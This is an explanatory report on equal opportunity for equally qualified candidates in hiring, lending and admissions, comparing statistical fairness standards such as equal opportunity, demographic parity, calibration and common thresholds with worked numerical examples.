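# Equal opportunity for equally qualified candidates, and how it differs from parity between groups

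## What does it mean to treat equally qualified candidates equally?

Equal opportunity for equally qualified candidates is a standard of fairness that requires whoever selects people for a job, a loan or a university place to treat equally qualified candidates equally, whatever group they belong to. Parity between groups instead requires that candidates from each group be selected in proportion to the group's number of candidates, even if the share who are qualified differs between groups.

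Few people reject the standard, but many disagree about what it requires. Much of the disagreement comes from the phrase "equally qualified", which can mean that two candidates look equally likely to succeed, given what the selector knows about them, or that both would in fact succeed. Statisticians have a different formula for each meaning.

### Careers open to talents

A famous early statement of the idea is Article 6 of the Declaration of the Rights of Man and of the Citizen (1789), in which France's National Assembly made all citizens equally eligible for public posts according to their ability, "without other distinction than that of their virtues and talents". Napoleon later claimed that the maxim of his own government was "the career open to talents, without distinction of birth or fortune", in words Barry O'Meara reported from St Helena (reproduced in the Musée de l'Armée's *The rise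 of Napoleon Bonaparte*, 2013). Birth still gave some advantage because, according to Engelsberg Ideas' *The Napoleonic myth of la méritocratie*, merit came from education, experience and cultural capital, which noble families could usually give their children.

Philosophers have since distinguished several ideas behind the slogan. Gideon Elford, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Equality of Opportunity* (2023), arranges them by how many obstacles each one counts as unfair. Formal equality of opportunity, a family of views, counts the fewest. On the least demanding of these views, people have equal opportunities so long as no law or threat keeps anyone out; a ban on women in the army would breach it. A more demanding version also requires the selector to publicize the position and rules out artificial hurdles, such as the literacy tests that once kept Black Americans from voting.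 The most demanding formal version also prohibits nepotism and direct discrimination by race, sex or religion.

Even the ban on discrimination has unclear limits. A director may need an actor of a particular race for a part. An employer who wants conscientious staff might favor women because survey data suggest that women are more conscientious on average, using sex as a stand-in for conscientiousness. A firm that marks down anyone likely to need long leave will disadvantage many women without asking about sex. The second example is the difficult one for selection by score, because scoring always involves inferring one fact about a candidate from others.

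Meritocratic equality of opportunity keeps all the formal conditions and also requires the selector to choose the best qualified. An employer who advertised widely, welcomed all applicants and then drew names from a hat would satisfy formal equality of opportunity but not the meritocratic kind. Authors use these labels differently. Elford uses the old phrase "careers open to talents" for the meritocratic idea, which the political philosopher John Rawls called "formal".

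Philosophers dispute how closely the two ideas are connected. Janet Radcliffe Richards holds that neither necessarily implies anything about the other. Andrew Mason replies, in effect, that nobody can tell unfair discrimination from fair selection without some account of what counts as a legitimate qualification. Mason has the stronger argument for the principle about equally qualified candidates, because two people are equals only relative to some qualification, which someone has to specify.

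Taken alone, though, the principle is weaker than the meritocratic idea, because it covers only comparisons between equals and leaves open how the better qualified should fare against the less qualified. The employer who draws names from a hat gives equally qualified people equal chances, because everybody gets the same chance. Equal treatment also cannot always mean the same decision. When two equally good applicants want one post, only one can get it, so the most that both can have is an equal chance.

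The principle is also a rule for selectors rather than a description of a just society. Elford separates these two uses of "equality of opportunity" and notes that even the meritocratic version doesn't settle which jobs should exist, what makes someone good at them or what they should pay. Nor does it cover how people came by their qualifications, which Rawls's "fair equality of opportunity" addresses.

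### Guion's definition

Researchers in the United States began to define the principle statistically after the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Title VII of the Act barred employers with 15 or more employees from discriminating by race, color, religion, sex or national origin, and the tests that firms used to pick staff immediately came under scrutiny. Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019) trace the research that followed in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*. Early in that research, in 1966, the industrial psychologist Robert Guion defined unfair discrimination as occurring when people who are equally likely to succeed in a job are not equally likely to get it.

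Guion's definition compares applicants' chances of succeeding in the job with their chances of being hired, so two equally good applicants can be treated equally even when there is only one post. The definition refers to persons, not groups. An employer who arbitrarily favored some applicants over their equals would violate it, even if the choice had nothing to do with race or sex.

The weak point of Guion's definition is that nobody can observe an applicant's probability of success. Guion knew this, as Hutchinson and Mitchell report. An employer can watch a new hire succeed or fail, but when hiring has only an estimate, which requires a sophisticated model. In 1971, Hillel Einhorn and Alan Bass turned the definition into a working procedure. The employer picks the lowest chance of success it will accept, say 70%, and then finds the test score in each group at which an applicant reaches that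 chance. Nancy Cole of the American College Testing Program described the procedure in *Bias in Selection*, a survey of rival definitions, and called it the employer's model because the employer decides how much risk to run.

### Two kinds of equals, and two meanings of "equal opportunity"

Suppose two loan applicants would both repay. The first has a long credit history, and the bank estimates her chance of repaying at 0.9. The second has hardly any history, and the bank estimates his chance at 0.5. They are equally qualified if judged by whether they would repay, but not by Guion's standard, which allows the bank to lend to her and refuse him.

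The principle that like cases should be treated alike does not determine which cases count as alike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* gives the example of COMPAS, a tool that many American states and localities use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news site ProPublica accused it of unfairness to Black defendants. Black and white defendants with the same score were equally likely to reoffend, so on one measure the tool treated like cases alike. But among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were much more likely than white defendants to have had a high-risk score. Both measures compare like cases, but the first counts defendants as alike if they have the same score, and the second if they later acted the same way.

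Cole built a selection rule on the likeness of outcomes. An applicant who would succeed if selected, Cole argued, deserves a guarantee of fairness, and that guarantee fails if the applicant's chance of selection depends on group membership. Write Y = 1 for a candidate who would succeed. Cole's condition for two groups A and B is then

P(selected | Y = 1, group A) = P(selected | Y = 1, group B),

where the vertical bar means "given that". If applicants who would succeed have a 0.80 chance of selection in one group, the selector must set the cutoff in the other group so that they have a 0.80 chance there too. Cole named this the equal opportunity model. Hutchinson and Mitchell date the idea to 1973 and identify it with the "equality of opportunity" that Moritz Hardt and colleagues introduced to machine learning in 2016.

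"Equal opportunity" names both a broad ideal and one equation, and the two are easy to confuse. An employer could satisfy Cole's equation while telling only friends about the job, because the equation compares only people who applied. It leaves out people who never heard of the vacancy, although they lacked an opportunity in the ordinary sense.

The ideal and Cole's equation also match only loosely in another way. *Relative notions of fairness*, a textbook chapter on machine learning, separates a narrow, a middle and a broad view of equality of opportunity. The narrow view, that similarly qualified people should have similar chances, sounds much like Cole's equation, but the chapter pairs it with a different test, that individuals who are similar for the task at hand get similar treatment. It lists parity in error rates, the family that includes Cole's equation, under the middle view, which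 holds that selectors should discount differences that stem from past injustice. These pairings are rough, as the chapter says, but they are a reason not to assume that meeting the equation achieves the ideal, or that everyone who defends the ideal wants the equation. In this report, "equal opportunity" without an adjective means the equation, and the philosophical ideas keep their adjectives (formal, meritocratic, fair).

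### The terms

A qualified candidate is one who would succeed if selected, for example by repaying the loan or doing the job well. People disagree about what should count as success, but once the selector has defined it, each candidate falls into one of four categories: qualified and selected, qualified and rejected, unqualified and selected, or unqualified and rejected. Suppose that 100 people from one group apply and an employer selects 50 of them.

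| | Selected | Rejected | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified (Y = 1) | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Unqualified (Y = 0) | 5 | 35 | 40 |
| All | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Five rates come out of this table:

- The base rate is the share of the group's candidates who are qualified: 60 of 100, or 60%.
- The selection rate is the share of all the group's candidates whom the employer selects: 50 of 100, or 50%.
- The true positive rate is the share of the group's qualified candidates whom the employer selects: 45 of 60, or 75%.
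- The false positive rate is the share of the group's unqualified candidates whom the employer selects: 5 of 40, or 12.5%.
- Precision is the share of the group's selected candidates who are qualified: 45 of 50, or 90%.

The true positive rate and precision are easy to confuse because both fractions have the same 45 people in the numerator. A qualified applicant has reason to care about the true positive rate, the chance that someone like her is hired, while the employer has reason to care about precision, the chance that a new hire does well. The employer can measure precision by waiting to see how its hires do. The true positive rate is harder to measure, because the employer never learns which of the 50 people it rejected would have done well.

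Three standards compare these rates between groups. Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates, so qualified candidates have the same chance of selection in every group. Equalized odds also requires equal false positive rates, so the same is true for unqualified candidates. Demographic parity requires equal selection rates, which a selector can check without knowing who is qualified.

A score is a number that estimates how likely a candidate is to be qualified, and a threshold is the score above which the selector accepts people. A selector with a common threshold uses the same one for every group, so equal scores get equal decisions. A score is calibrated if candidates with the same score are equally likely to be qualified, whatever their group. The philosopher Brian Hedden defends a stricter version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, in which the share of qualified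 people at each score must also match the score itself: of the candidates at 0.9, in any group, 90% are qualified. Some selectors, such as a recruiter's search page, produce a ranked list instead of a yes or no. Exposure, the attention a candidate gets from a position in the list, is what matters in those cases.

### The applicant pool

The following comparison of selection rules uses an invented pool of 2,000 candidates, 1,000 from group A and 1,000 from group B, who compete for 700 places. Each candidate has a score of 0.9, 0.5 or 0.1, calibrated in Hedden's strict sense, so multiplying the number of candidates at each score by the score gives the number who are qualified.

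| Score | Group A: candidates | Group A: qualified | Group B: candidates | Group B: qualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 500 | 450 | 200 | 180 |
| 0.5 | 300 | 150 | 300 | 150 |
| 0.1 | 200 | 20 | 500 | 50 |
| All | 1,000 | 620 | 1,000 | 380 |

The base rate is therefore 62% in group A and 38% in group B. These numbers don't explain the gap, which could come from schooling, past discrimination or who chose to apply.

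Selection in this example is easier than in real life in two ways. In both groups, the share of candidates who are qualified at each score exactly matches the score, whereas real scores are only approximately this accurate. The table also shows how many rejected candidates would have succeeded, which no real selector finds out. Even so, the selector cannot tell which individuals are qualified. In Group B, 50 qualified people score 0.1, and the selector's evidence does not distinguish them from the 450 unqualified people with the same score. There are also 1,000 qualified candidates for 700 places, so at least 300 qualified people will be rejected under any rule.

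The selector can use one of three rules to fill the 700 places. Under a common threshold, the selector applies the same cutoff score to both groups. Under equal opportunity, the selector accepts the same share of the qualified candidates in each group. Under demographic parity, the selector accepts the same share of all the candidates in each group. Under every rule, the selector fills all the places and takes the candidates with higher scores first within each group. If there is room for only some of a group's candidates with the same score, the selector draws lots among them.

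## When are two candidates equally qualified?

In the invented pool of 2,000 candidates, each candidate's score is also their chance of success, so nobody can tell two people with the same score apart. Real selectors have exam marks, references and credit files, which they can use to compare people in at least five ways.

| Two candidates are equally qualified if they have the same... | Who compares candidates this way | What the selector knows when deciding |
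|---|---|---|
| test score | A college that admits by exam result | The score itself |
| estimated chance of success | Guion; most lenders | An estimate, as good as the model behind it |
| actual outcome | Cole | Nothing yet |
| standing within their own group | A university department hiring across research fields | A rough rank, from the candidates it has seen |
| contribution to the set of people chosen | A coach picking a team | An estimate that changes with the other picks |

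A selector who cares about actual outcomes has to estimate them, and two people with the same test score can get different estimates because they belong to different groups.

### Kelley's formula

Suppose Anna and Ben both score 110 on a test. The average score is 100 in Anna's group and 90 in Ben's. Every test score includes some luck, and a formula named after the psychologist Truman Kelley gives the best estimate of a person's true ability once luck is taken into account:

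estimate = reliability × score + (1 − reliability) × group mean.

Reliability is the share of the variation in a group's scores that comes from real differences in ability. If it is 1, the test is exact and the group mean drops out. If it is 0, the scores are pure noise, and the best estimate for everyone is the group mean. With a reliability of 0.8, the two estimates are

Anna: 0.8 × 110 + 0.2 × 100 = 108

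Ben: 0.8 × 110 + 0.2 × 90 = 106.

Both estimates are below 110 because ordinary candidates are more common than exceptional ones, so a high score more often comes from an ordinary candidate who did unusually well than from an exceptional candidate who did unusually badly. A score of 110 is further above the average in Ben's group, so luck probably contributed more to his score.

Anna and Ben are equally qualified if they are judged by their test scores. If they are judged by the estimates of their ability, Ben would have to score 112.5 to be Anna's equal. If both have a true ability of exactly 110, each would average 110 on the test over many sittings, but Anna's estimates would average 108 and Ben's 106. Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, derive the general result that if a test is equally reliable in two groups, then at every level of true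 ability, members of the group with the lower mean get lower estimates on average.

A two-point gap can matter a lot near a cutoff. Suppose the standard deviation is 10 points for true ability within each group and 5 points for the test's error, which gives the reliability of 0.8. An employer who hires everyone whose estimate is above 107 will hire Anna if she scores above 108.75 and Ben if he scores above 111.25. If both have a true ability of 110, Anna has a 60% chance of being hired and Ben has a 40% chance.

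An employer who ignored groups and hired everyone scoring above 110 would give applicants whose true ability is 110 a 50% chance of being hired, whichever group they belonged to. But applicants from different groups with the same score would get the same decision even though their expected abilities differed by two points. As long as the test is imperfect and the group means differ, no pair of cutoffs can give equally able people the same chance of being hired and also treat people with the same estimated ability alike.

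### Accurate prediction or discrimination?

Economists call it statistical discrimination when an employer who cannot observe ability directly uses group membership as evidence of it. Edmund Phelps modeled this formally in 1972, using Kelley's formula. The employer in his model dislikes no group and wants only the most productive workers. *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action* (Fang and Moro, 2010) surveys the explanations of group inequality that economists have since built on this idea.

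Aigner and Cain deny that Phelps's model describes economic discrimination. They define it as unequal pay for equal productivity, and a test score is only evidence of productivity. They argue that if Anna's group really is more able on average, paying Anna and Ben the same for the same score would discriminate against Anna. Under Kelley's formula, each group's average pay matches its average productivity. Some individuals will still earn less than their productivity warrants, but that happens within every group because no test measures productivity perfectly.

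Ben could object that he deserves to be judged on his own characteristics, not his group's. Aigner and Cain question whether a test score is a person's "own" characteristic, since it also places the person in a group of people with the same score. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a selector can avoid generalizing. It is a weaker defense of generalizing from race or sex, because Ben can study for the test but can do almost nothing about his group's average.

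Supporters of meritocracy can also disagree about using group averages, depending on what they think a competition is for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes those who value the procedure, because it gives every candidate a fair chance, from those who value the result, because the best person gets the job. People who value the procedure have a direct reason to object to a proxy that holds back a qualified applicant, however much money it saves the firm. People who value the result can object too, either because they think some methods are wrong whatever the outcome or because a cheap proxy still misses some of the best candidates.

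Aigner and Cain's defense holds only if employers are right about each group's average ability. They expect competition to correct mistakes, since firms that misjudge workers lose out to firms that don't. But an employer that underrates a group will hire few of its members, so it collects little evidence of its mistake, and the mistake can persist. Aigner and Cain themselves allow that a real gap in average ability may come from discrimination in schooling, and that paying people by expected productivity need not be good social policy.

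An employer can therefore predict accurately and still treat candidates unequally. When the group means are correct, the employer who prefers Anna is predicting as well as the evidence permits, yet gives Ben a worse chance than an equally able member of Anna's group.

### When the test is noisier for one group

Equally able people can have unequal chances, even when their groups have the same average ability, if a test measures one group less precisely than the other. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit and Differential Variance*, by Emelianov, Gast and colleagues, calls this difference in precision "differential variance". It may arise because one group's performance varies more from one test to the next, or because selectors have less experience with that group. For example, only one woman ran any of France's top 40 companies between 2016 and 2020, so the people who hire chief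 executives there have had little practice in judging female candidates.

Emelianov and colleagues compare a selector who takes the highest raw scores with one who knows how noisy the test is in each group and adjusts the scores with Kelley's formula. The table shows an example in which two groups have the same distribution of true ability, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. The test has a reliability of 0.8 in the first group and 0.5 in the second. The table gives the share of each group that passes a strict cutoff of 115 and a lenient one of 85.

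| Cutoff | Raw score: precise test | Raw score: noisy test | Kelley estimate: precise test | Kelley estimate: noisy test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 115 (strict) | 9% | 14% | 5% | 2% |
| 85 (lenient) | 91% | 86% | 95% | 98% |

Noise spreads raw scores out, so the group with the noisy test has more very high and very low scores. A strict cutoff on raw scores therefore favors that group, and a lenient one hurts it. Kelley's formula has the opposite effect. It moves noisy scores further toward the average because they carry less information, so the estimates bunch together around 100. Few reach 115, but nearly all clear 85. Emelianov and colleagues prove that if the groups have the same distribution of ability and the scores are unbiased, the advantage in both cases switches from one group to the other when the selector takes exactly half of all candidates. If the groups differ in average ability,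 or the scores are biased against one of them, the switch happens at some other point.

The effect is severe for a strong candidate. Suppose two people, one from each group, both have a true ability of 120. The selector has no prejudice or false beliefs about either group, and requires an estimated ability of at least 115. The candidate with the precise test needs a score of 118.75 and has a 60% chance of getting it, while the candidate with the noisy test needs 130 and has a 16% chance.

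Comparing raw scores doesn't solve the problem, because it treats a 115 on the noisy test as equal to a 115 on the precise one, even though the expected abilities are 107.5 and 112. Emelianov and colleagues show that, under the same assumptions, a selector who uses raw scores would choose better people on average by taking the same share of each group, unless the selector takes exactly half the candidates. In simulations where ability did not follow a bell curve, equal shares sometimes lowered the average quality of this selector's choices, by at most 0.1%, and raised it by as much as 60%. For a selector who already uses Kelley's formula, equal shares can only lower expected quality.

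Noisy tests do more harm in hiring than in setting pay. If an employer hires everybody and pays them by estimated ability, people with noisy tests lose when they score above average and gain when they score below it, and the two effects cancel out across the group. A strict hiring cutoff excludes the low scorers, so their gains no longer offset the high scorers' losses. Aigner and Cain give an extreme example, based on work by the psychologist R. L. Thorndike, in which a test is perfect for white applicants and worthless for Black applicants of the same average ability. The employer then estimates every Black applicant's ability as average, so an employer looking for above-average workers hires half of the white applicants and none of the Black ones. Aigner and Cain suggest that employers could pay for tests better suited to the group that existing tests measure badly, much as they already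 test foreign workers in their own languages.

### Standing within one's own group

Kelley's formula assumes that a point on the test stands for the same amount of ability in every group, but often nobody knows whether it does. In *Meritocratic Fairness for Cross-Population Selection*, Kearns, Roth and Wu (2017) imagine a university department with three posts to fill in any area of research. Publication habits, citation counts and the style of recommendation letters differ so much between fields that the candidates' raw records are not comparable. The three researchers instead define a candidate's quality as the share of people in the same field who are less able, so two candidates from different fields are equally qualified if each is better than 95% of their own field.

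This definition puts Ben ahead of Anna, the reverse of Kelley's estimate. With the spread of scores assumed earlier, Anna's 110 is higher than about 81% of the scores in her group, while Ben's 110 is higher than about 96% of the scores in his.

The right order depends on why the group means differ by ten points. If the gap reflects a real difference in the ability the job requires, Kelley's formula is the better guide, and ranking by percentile would pass over the more able person. But the test may score everyone in Ben's group ten points too low, for example because only Anna's group can afford preparation courses. Then Ben's corrected score is 120, his group's corrected mean is 100, and Kelley's formula gives him an estimate of 116 against Anna's 108. A selector cannot tell from the scores alone which explanation is true, and needs outside evidence, such as how people from both groups with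 the same score later perform. Even this evidence can mislead if the performance records are biased.

A selector who ranks candidates by their true percentile within their own group selects about the same share of each large group, which amounts to demographic parity.

True percentiles are themselves unknown. The best candidate in a field this year might be mediocre in a normal year, and a department that sees a handful of applicants cannot tell. Kearns and colleagues therefore distinguish three versions of the requirement that a worse candidate never be preferred to a better one:

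- After the decision, everyone selected must be at least as good as everyone rejected. No selector can guarantee this without knowing the true percentiles.
- Given the actual applicants, a better candidate must have at least as high a chance as a worse one. To satisfy this exactly, the selector must give every applicant the same chance, since any preference might favor the wrong person.
- Averaged over all the applicant pools that might have turned up, a better candidate must have at least as high a chance. When the groups are the same size, a selector can satisfy this by taking the people with the highest observed percentiles.

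Under the second version, the employer again ends up drawing names from a hat. Kearns and colleagues avoid this by relaxing the requirement slightly, so that a worse candidate's chance of being picked may exceed a better one's by a small factor. Their algorithm scores candidates by their observed ranks, adds random noise to the scores, and picks the top few, so people with similar ranks have similar chances. As the pool grows, the expected loss in quality shrinks toward zero.

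### Contribution to the set

A selector who needs a team may have no use for a second person with the same strengths as the first. *On Meritocracy in Optimal Set Selection* (Kleine Buening et al., 2021) therefore defines a person's merit as their expected marginal contribution, which is how much they add to the value of the chosen set, averaged over the sets the selector might choose.

For example, an agency wants to hire two translators and values a team by adding up the quality scores of its best translator in each language. Two applicants score 9 in French, and a third scores 6 in German. Either French translator adds 9 to a team with the German translator but nothing to a team with the other French translator. If both possible partners are equally likely, each French translator's expected contribution is 4.5. The German translator adds 6 with either partner and so has the most merit,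 despite having the lowest individual score.

*Sequential Cohort Selection under Uncertainty* (Yiepnou and Dimitrakakis, 2025) applies this kind of reasoning to university admissions, where the policy has to be fixed before anyone knows who will apply. It values a class by adding up the logarithms of the class's total grades in each course, then subtracting a penalty for each student. The logarithm makes extra points worth less in a course where the class is already strong, so an applicant has more merit if they are good at courses where the rest of the class is weak. *Meritocratic Fairness via K-Shapley Values in Budgeted Combinatorial Bandits with Full-Bandit Feedback* (2026) considers selectors who repeatedly choose sets of options, and uses a stricter standard under which how often an option is selected should be proportional to its contribution. Choosing every option equally often is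 unfair by that standard, and a method that looks only for the best few can be unfair too.

Defining merit by contribution to a team suits orchestras and research groups, where people's work fits together. But under this definition, an applicant's merit can fall just because a similar person applied. Merit also depends entirely on what the selector values in a team. If a translation agency's clients disliked German accents, a German translator would contribute less and so have less merit.

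### Can other people's preferences be a qualification?

Some qualities matter in a job because of how other people respond to them. Philosophers call these reaction qualifications. Many are harmless, as when a shop wants assistants whom customers find polite or a comedy club wants acts that make people laugh. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a harder case, in which a restaurant owner has no racial prejudice but most of the customers are racist. The owner wants a waiter who is punctual, diligent and honest, and who above all will bring customers back. Any applicant from a minority those customers despise will do worse on that last criterion. If bringing customers back is a qualification, choosing the best qualified means turning such applicants away because of their race.

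One approach is to count only what a person does in the job. A comedian's ability to make an audience laugh then counts, because the act is the work itself, but a racist diner's objection to a waiter doesn't, because it isn't a response to his service. Aigner and Cain similarly measure productivity by physical output or actual job performance. Otherwise, they note, anyone could explain discrimination away by attaching a cost to some trait of the group that has nothing to do with its work. By the same reasoning, an employer may fairly ask whether an applicant cooperates well with colleagues, but not count it against her that the existing staff refuse to cooperate with women.

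Judging whether two candidates are equally qualified is sometimes hard because employers also decide what the job involves. Suppose a factory has four workstations, which require strength, quick thinking, dexterity and attention to detail. If each worker stays at one station, the best applicants are specialists. If workers change stations every few weeks, versatile people do better, and if they move between stations all day, people who can switch quickly have the advantage. Two applicants who are equally qualified under one schedule may be far apart under another, and the meritocratic idea gives no reason to prefer any of the three schedules.

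Qualifications must be chosen before any statistical test of fairness can be applied, because they determine who counts as qualified (Y = 1). A restaurant owner who defines success as repeat business will record a good waiter as a failure if racist customers don't come back. The owner could then satisfy equal opportunity exactly and still reject most minority applicants who would have served customers well.

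## What does one threshold for everyone achieve?

A selector can meet Guion's standard by estimating each candidate's chance of success as accurately as the evidence allows and then applying one threshold to everyone. This procedure also gives the selector the largest number of qualified people.

### Why one threshold selects the most qualified people

Suppose a lender earns $1,000 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses $4,000 on a default. If p is an applicant's chance of repaying, the lender expects to gain

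1,000p − 4,000(1 − p) dollars,

which is more than zero when p is above 0.8. The lender should therefore lend to everyone above 0.8 and to nobody below it. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, derive the general formula for the best threshold, which depends only on the gains from correct decisions and the losses from mistakes. If these are the same for all applicants, so is the best threshold.

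Many selectors instead have a fixed number of places and set the threshold to fill them. Suppose such a selector accepts someone with a 0.5 chance of being qualified and rejects someone with a 0.9 chance. Swapping the two fills the same number of places and raises the expected number of qualified people selected by 0.4. The selector can keep making such swaps until no rejected candidate has a higher score than a selected one, which a common threshold achieves directly.

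In the invented applicant pool, exactly 700 candidates have a score of 0.9, so they fill the 700 places. The selector takes 500 people from group A, of whom 450 are qualified, and 200 from group B, of whom 180 are qualified, for a total of 630 qualified people. If the selector gave ten of group A's places to group B candidates with a score of 0.5, it would lose nine qualified people and gain five. With 800 places, the selector would draw lots for the last 100 among the 600 candidates with a score of 0.5, giving each a one in six chance regardless of group.

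Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, prove that a common threshold is best in both situations, and estimate the effects of abandoning it. They used the records of 3,377 defendants in Broward County, Florida, where judges decide whom to detain before trial. "Selection" here means detention, and the score is the estimated chance that a defendant would commit a violent crime if released. Every rule they compared detained 30% of defendants. When they required equal detention rates for Black and white defendants, a common threshold would have released 17% of the people detained, and violent crime by released defendants rose by an estimated 9%. These figures rely on arrests, which are an imperfect record of crime.

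The common threshold also had a drawback in Broward County, where it detained 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. In the applicant pool, it selects half of group A and a fifth of group B, and qualified people in group B are less likely to be selected than qualified people in group A.

### Similar treatment for similar people

With a threshold of 0.80, an applicant at 0.81 gets a loan and an applicant at 0.79 does not, although the two are almost equally likely to repay. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) proposes limiting such jumps by requiring that people who are similar for the task at hand get similar treatment.

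The condition applies to people's chances, so it allows the selector to decide partly at random. Write M(x) for the chances of each outcome that the selector gives to person x, and d(x, y) for the distance between persons x and y, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how much they differ for the task. The condition is

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y),

where D measures the difference between the two people's chances. For a simple yes or no, D is the gap between their chances of a yes. If two applicants are 0.1 apart and one has a 70% chance of a loan, the other must have a chance between 60% and 80%.

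An employer who hired at random would meet the condition, because every candidate would have the same chance. To avoid such wasteful rules, Dwork and colleagues let the selector pursue its own aim, such as profit, as far as the condition permits. They show that a computer can find the best permitted rule efficiently.

Suppose the distance between two candidates in the applicant pool is the difference between their scores. The common threshold then violates the condition, because candidates at 0.9 are certain of a place and candidates at 0.5 have no chance of one, although they are only 0.4 apart. The best rule that meets the condition gives candidates at 0.9 a 72% chance, candidates at 0.5 a 32% chance and candidates at 0.1 no chance. It selects about 552 qualified people instead of 630. But the common threshold would meet the condition under a different distance measure that put everyone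 at 0.9 a distance of 1 from everyone else.

The condition therefore has little content until someone chooses the distance measure. Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that justifying a measure is among the hardest parts of their approach. They suggest that a regulator could impose one or a civil rights organization could propose one, and that it should be public and open to revision. Lenders and colleges already use rough versions of such measures, including credit scores and combinations of grades and test results.

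The hardest comparisons are between people from different groups. Dwork and colleagues write that machine learning might find reasonable distances within a group, but that comparisons across groups may take human insight. Anna and Ben, who both scored 110 on the same test, are at distance zero if only the test score matters, but not if the selector uses Kelley's formula or ranks each within their own group. Dwork and colleagues note that supporters of affirmative action may think the usual measure misses potential that people had no chance to develop. Supporters who think so would treat the strongest members of a disadvantaged group as similar to the strongest members of the other group.

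A selector could also ask experts to judge how similar pairs of people are. But a pool of 2,000 candidates contains almost two million pairs, so the experts could judge only a small sample. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) uses such a sample and offers a weaker guarantee, because no method can ensure from a sample that the condition holds for every pair.

### Never favoring a worse candidate over a better one

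*Fairness in Learning* (Joseph, Kearns and colleagues, 2016) needs no separate distance measure because it compares candidates only by their expected performance. Under its rule, a selector may give one candidate a higher chance of selection than another only if the first is better. A common threshold follows this rule if the selector knows everyone's chance of success. The rule is harder to follow when the selector is still learning those chances.

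Joseph and colleagues study a problem like that of a lender who sorts applicants into categories without knowing how often people in each category repay. In every round, the lender chooses one category to lend to and sees whether the borrower repays. Ordinary learning algorithms quickly favor the categories that look best, even though early results can be misleading. Joseph and colleagues instead require that, with high probability, the lender never favors a worse category over a better one.

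Their algorithm, FairBandits, keeps a confidence interval for each category, which is a range that very probably contains the true repayment rate. Suppose there are three categories with these intervals:

| Category | Interval early on | Interval after many loans |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 to 0.90 | 0.76 to 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.55 to 0.75 | 0.61 to 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.46 to 0.54 |

Early on, the intervals for categories 1 and 2 overlap, so either could be better and the lender must give them the same chance. The same is true of categories 2 and 3. Each category therefore has a one in three chance, although the lender can already be confident that category 1 is better than category 3. Once the intervals separate, the lender chooses category 1 every time from then on.

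This caution makes learning much slower. To do much better than choosing at random, a lender needs a number of rounds roughly proportional to k without the fairness rule, and roughly k³ rounds with it. Joseph and colleagues prove that no algorithm that follows the rule can avoid this in the worst case. For ten categories, the rule requires about 100 times as many rounds, ignoring constant factors. In the worst case, the repayment rates of neighboring categories differ by only about 1/k, and detecting such a small difference takes about k² loans to a category. The lender has to spread its loans evenly over k categories until then, so the total is about k³.

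A lender can need far more rounds when it has to learn from many facts about each applicant. If the chance of repaying is a weighted sum of those facts, learning stays manageable. But suppose people repay only if they have some unknown combination of features, such as a college degree, a clean driving record and no past defaults. The number of rounds can then grow exponentially with the number of facts the lender considers.

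The rule helps an employer who underrates a group discover the mistake, because the employer has to keep hiring from the group until there is good evidence that its candidates are worse. This harms better candidates, because they have no advantage over worse ones while the employer is learning.

The original model also assumes that one applicant arrives from each group in every round. *Fair Algorithms for Infinite and Contextual Bandits* (2016) removes this assumption, so a company can choose any number of people from a large pool without knowing their groups. *Group Meritocratic Fairness in Linear Contextual Bandits* (2022) compares candidates by relative rank instead of expected performance, and its selection method satisfies demographic parity on average.

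### The case for a common threshold

Most selectors must decide before they are certain who is better. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that selectors should usually make the most accurate estimates they can and treat people with similar estimates similarly. A common threshold holds everyone to the same standard. It also avoids taste-based discrimination, in which a lender or employer gives up profit to avoid dealing with certain people. The economist Gary Becker, who introduced the idea in 1957, applied it to people who act from ignorance as well as those who act from prejudice. A lender who applies the most profitable threshold to accurate estimates gives up no profit, so it doesn't discriminate in this sense.

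Corbett-Davies and Goel also argue that a common threshold can be best for each group. Borrowers who default pay fees and penalties and find it harder to borrow again, so a lower threshold for a disadvantaged group could harm some of the people it was meant to help. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) explains more generally that if the best threshold depends only on gains and losses that are the same for everyone, it is also best within every subgroup.

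This argument is much weaker when the number of places is fixed. In the applicant pool, moving a place from a group A candidate at 0.9 to a group B candidate at 0.5 lowers the expected number of qualified people selected, but raises the number from group B. The common threshold is best for the selector and for anyone who depends on the quality of the selector's choices, but members of group B could do better under another rule.

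Corbett-Davies and Goel call the common threshold a natural starting point and list several situations in which it may be wrong. First, the same mistake may harm some people more than others. A policymaker might think it worse to detain a single parent than someone without children, and so require a higher risk before detaining the parent. Second, one choice may affect the value of the next, as when a university's students all benefit from a diverse class. Third, the score may predict the wrong outcome. If police arrest Black people more often than white people for the same drug offense, a score that predicts arrests will overstate how often Black people offend.

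### A lender who looks only at the neighborhood

Corbett-Davies and Goel also show how a lender could use a common threshold to discriminate. Suppose Black and white applicants from the same neighborhood repay equally often, but Black applicants tend to live in neighborhoods where more people default. A lender who wants to exclude Black applicants can base its score on neighborhood alone. The score is calibrated, because people with the same score repay equally often whatever their race. The lender can apply one threshold and refuse nearly all Black applicants, including many who would qualify if the lender considered their income and credit history. Redlining, the illegal practice of denying loans to certain neighborhoods, worked similarly.

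A coarse score can hide large differences within a group. Suppose that in the applicant pool, group A lives in one neighborhood and group B in another, and a lender with 700 loans to make scores applicants by neighborhood alone. Everyone in group A gets 0.62 and everyone in group B gets 0.38, which are the groups' correct average repayment rates. A threshold of 0.5 then excludes all of group B, including 200 people who would get 0.9 under a more detailed score. If the lender picks 700 borrowers at random from group A, about 434 will repay, compared with 630 under the detailed score.

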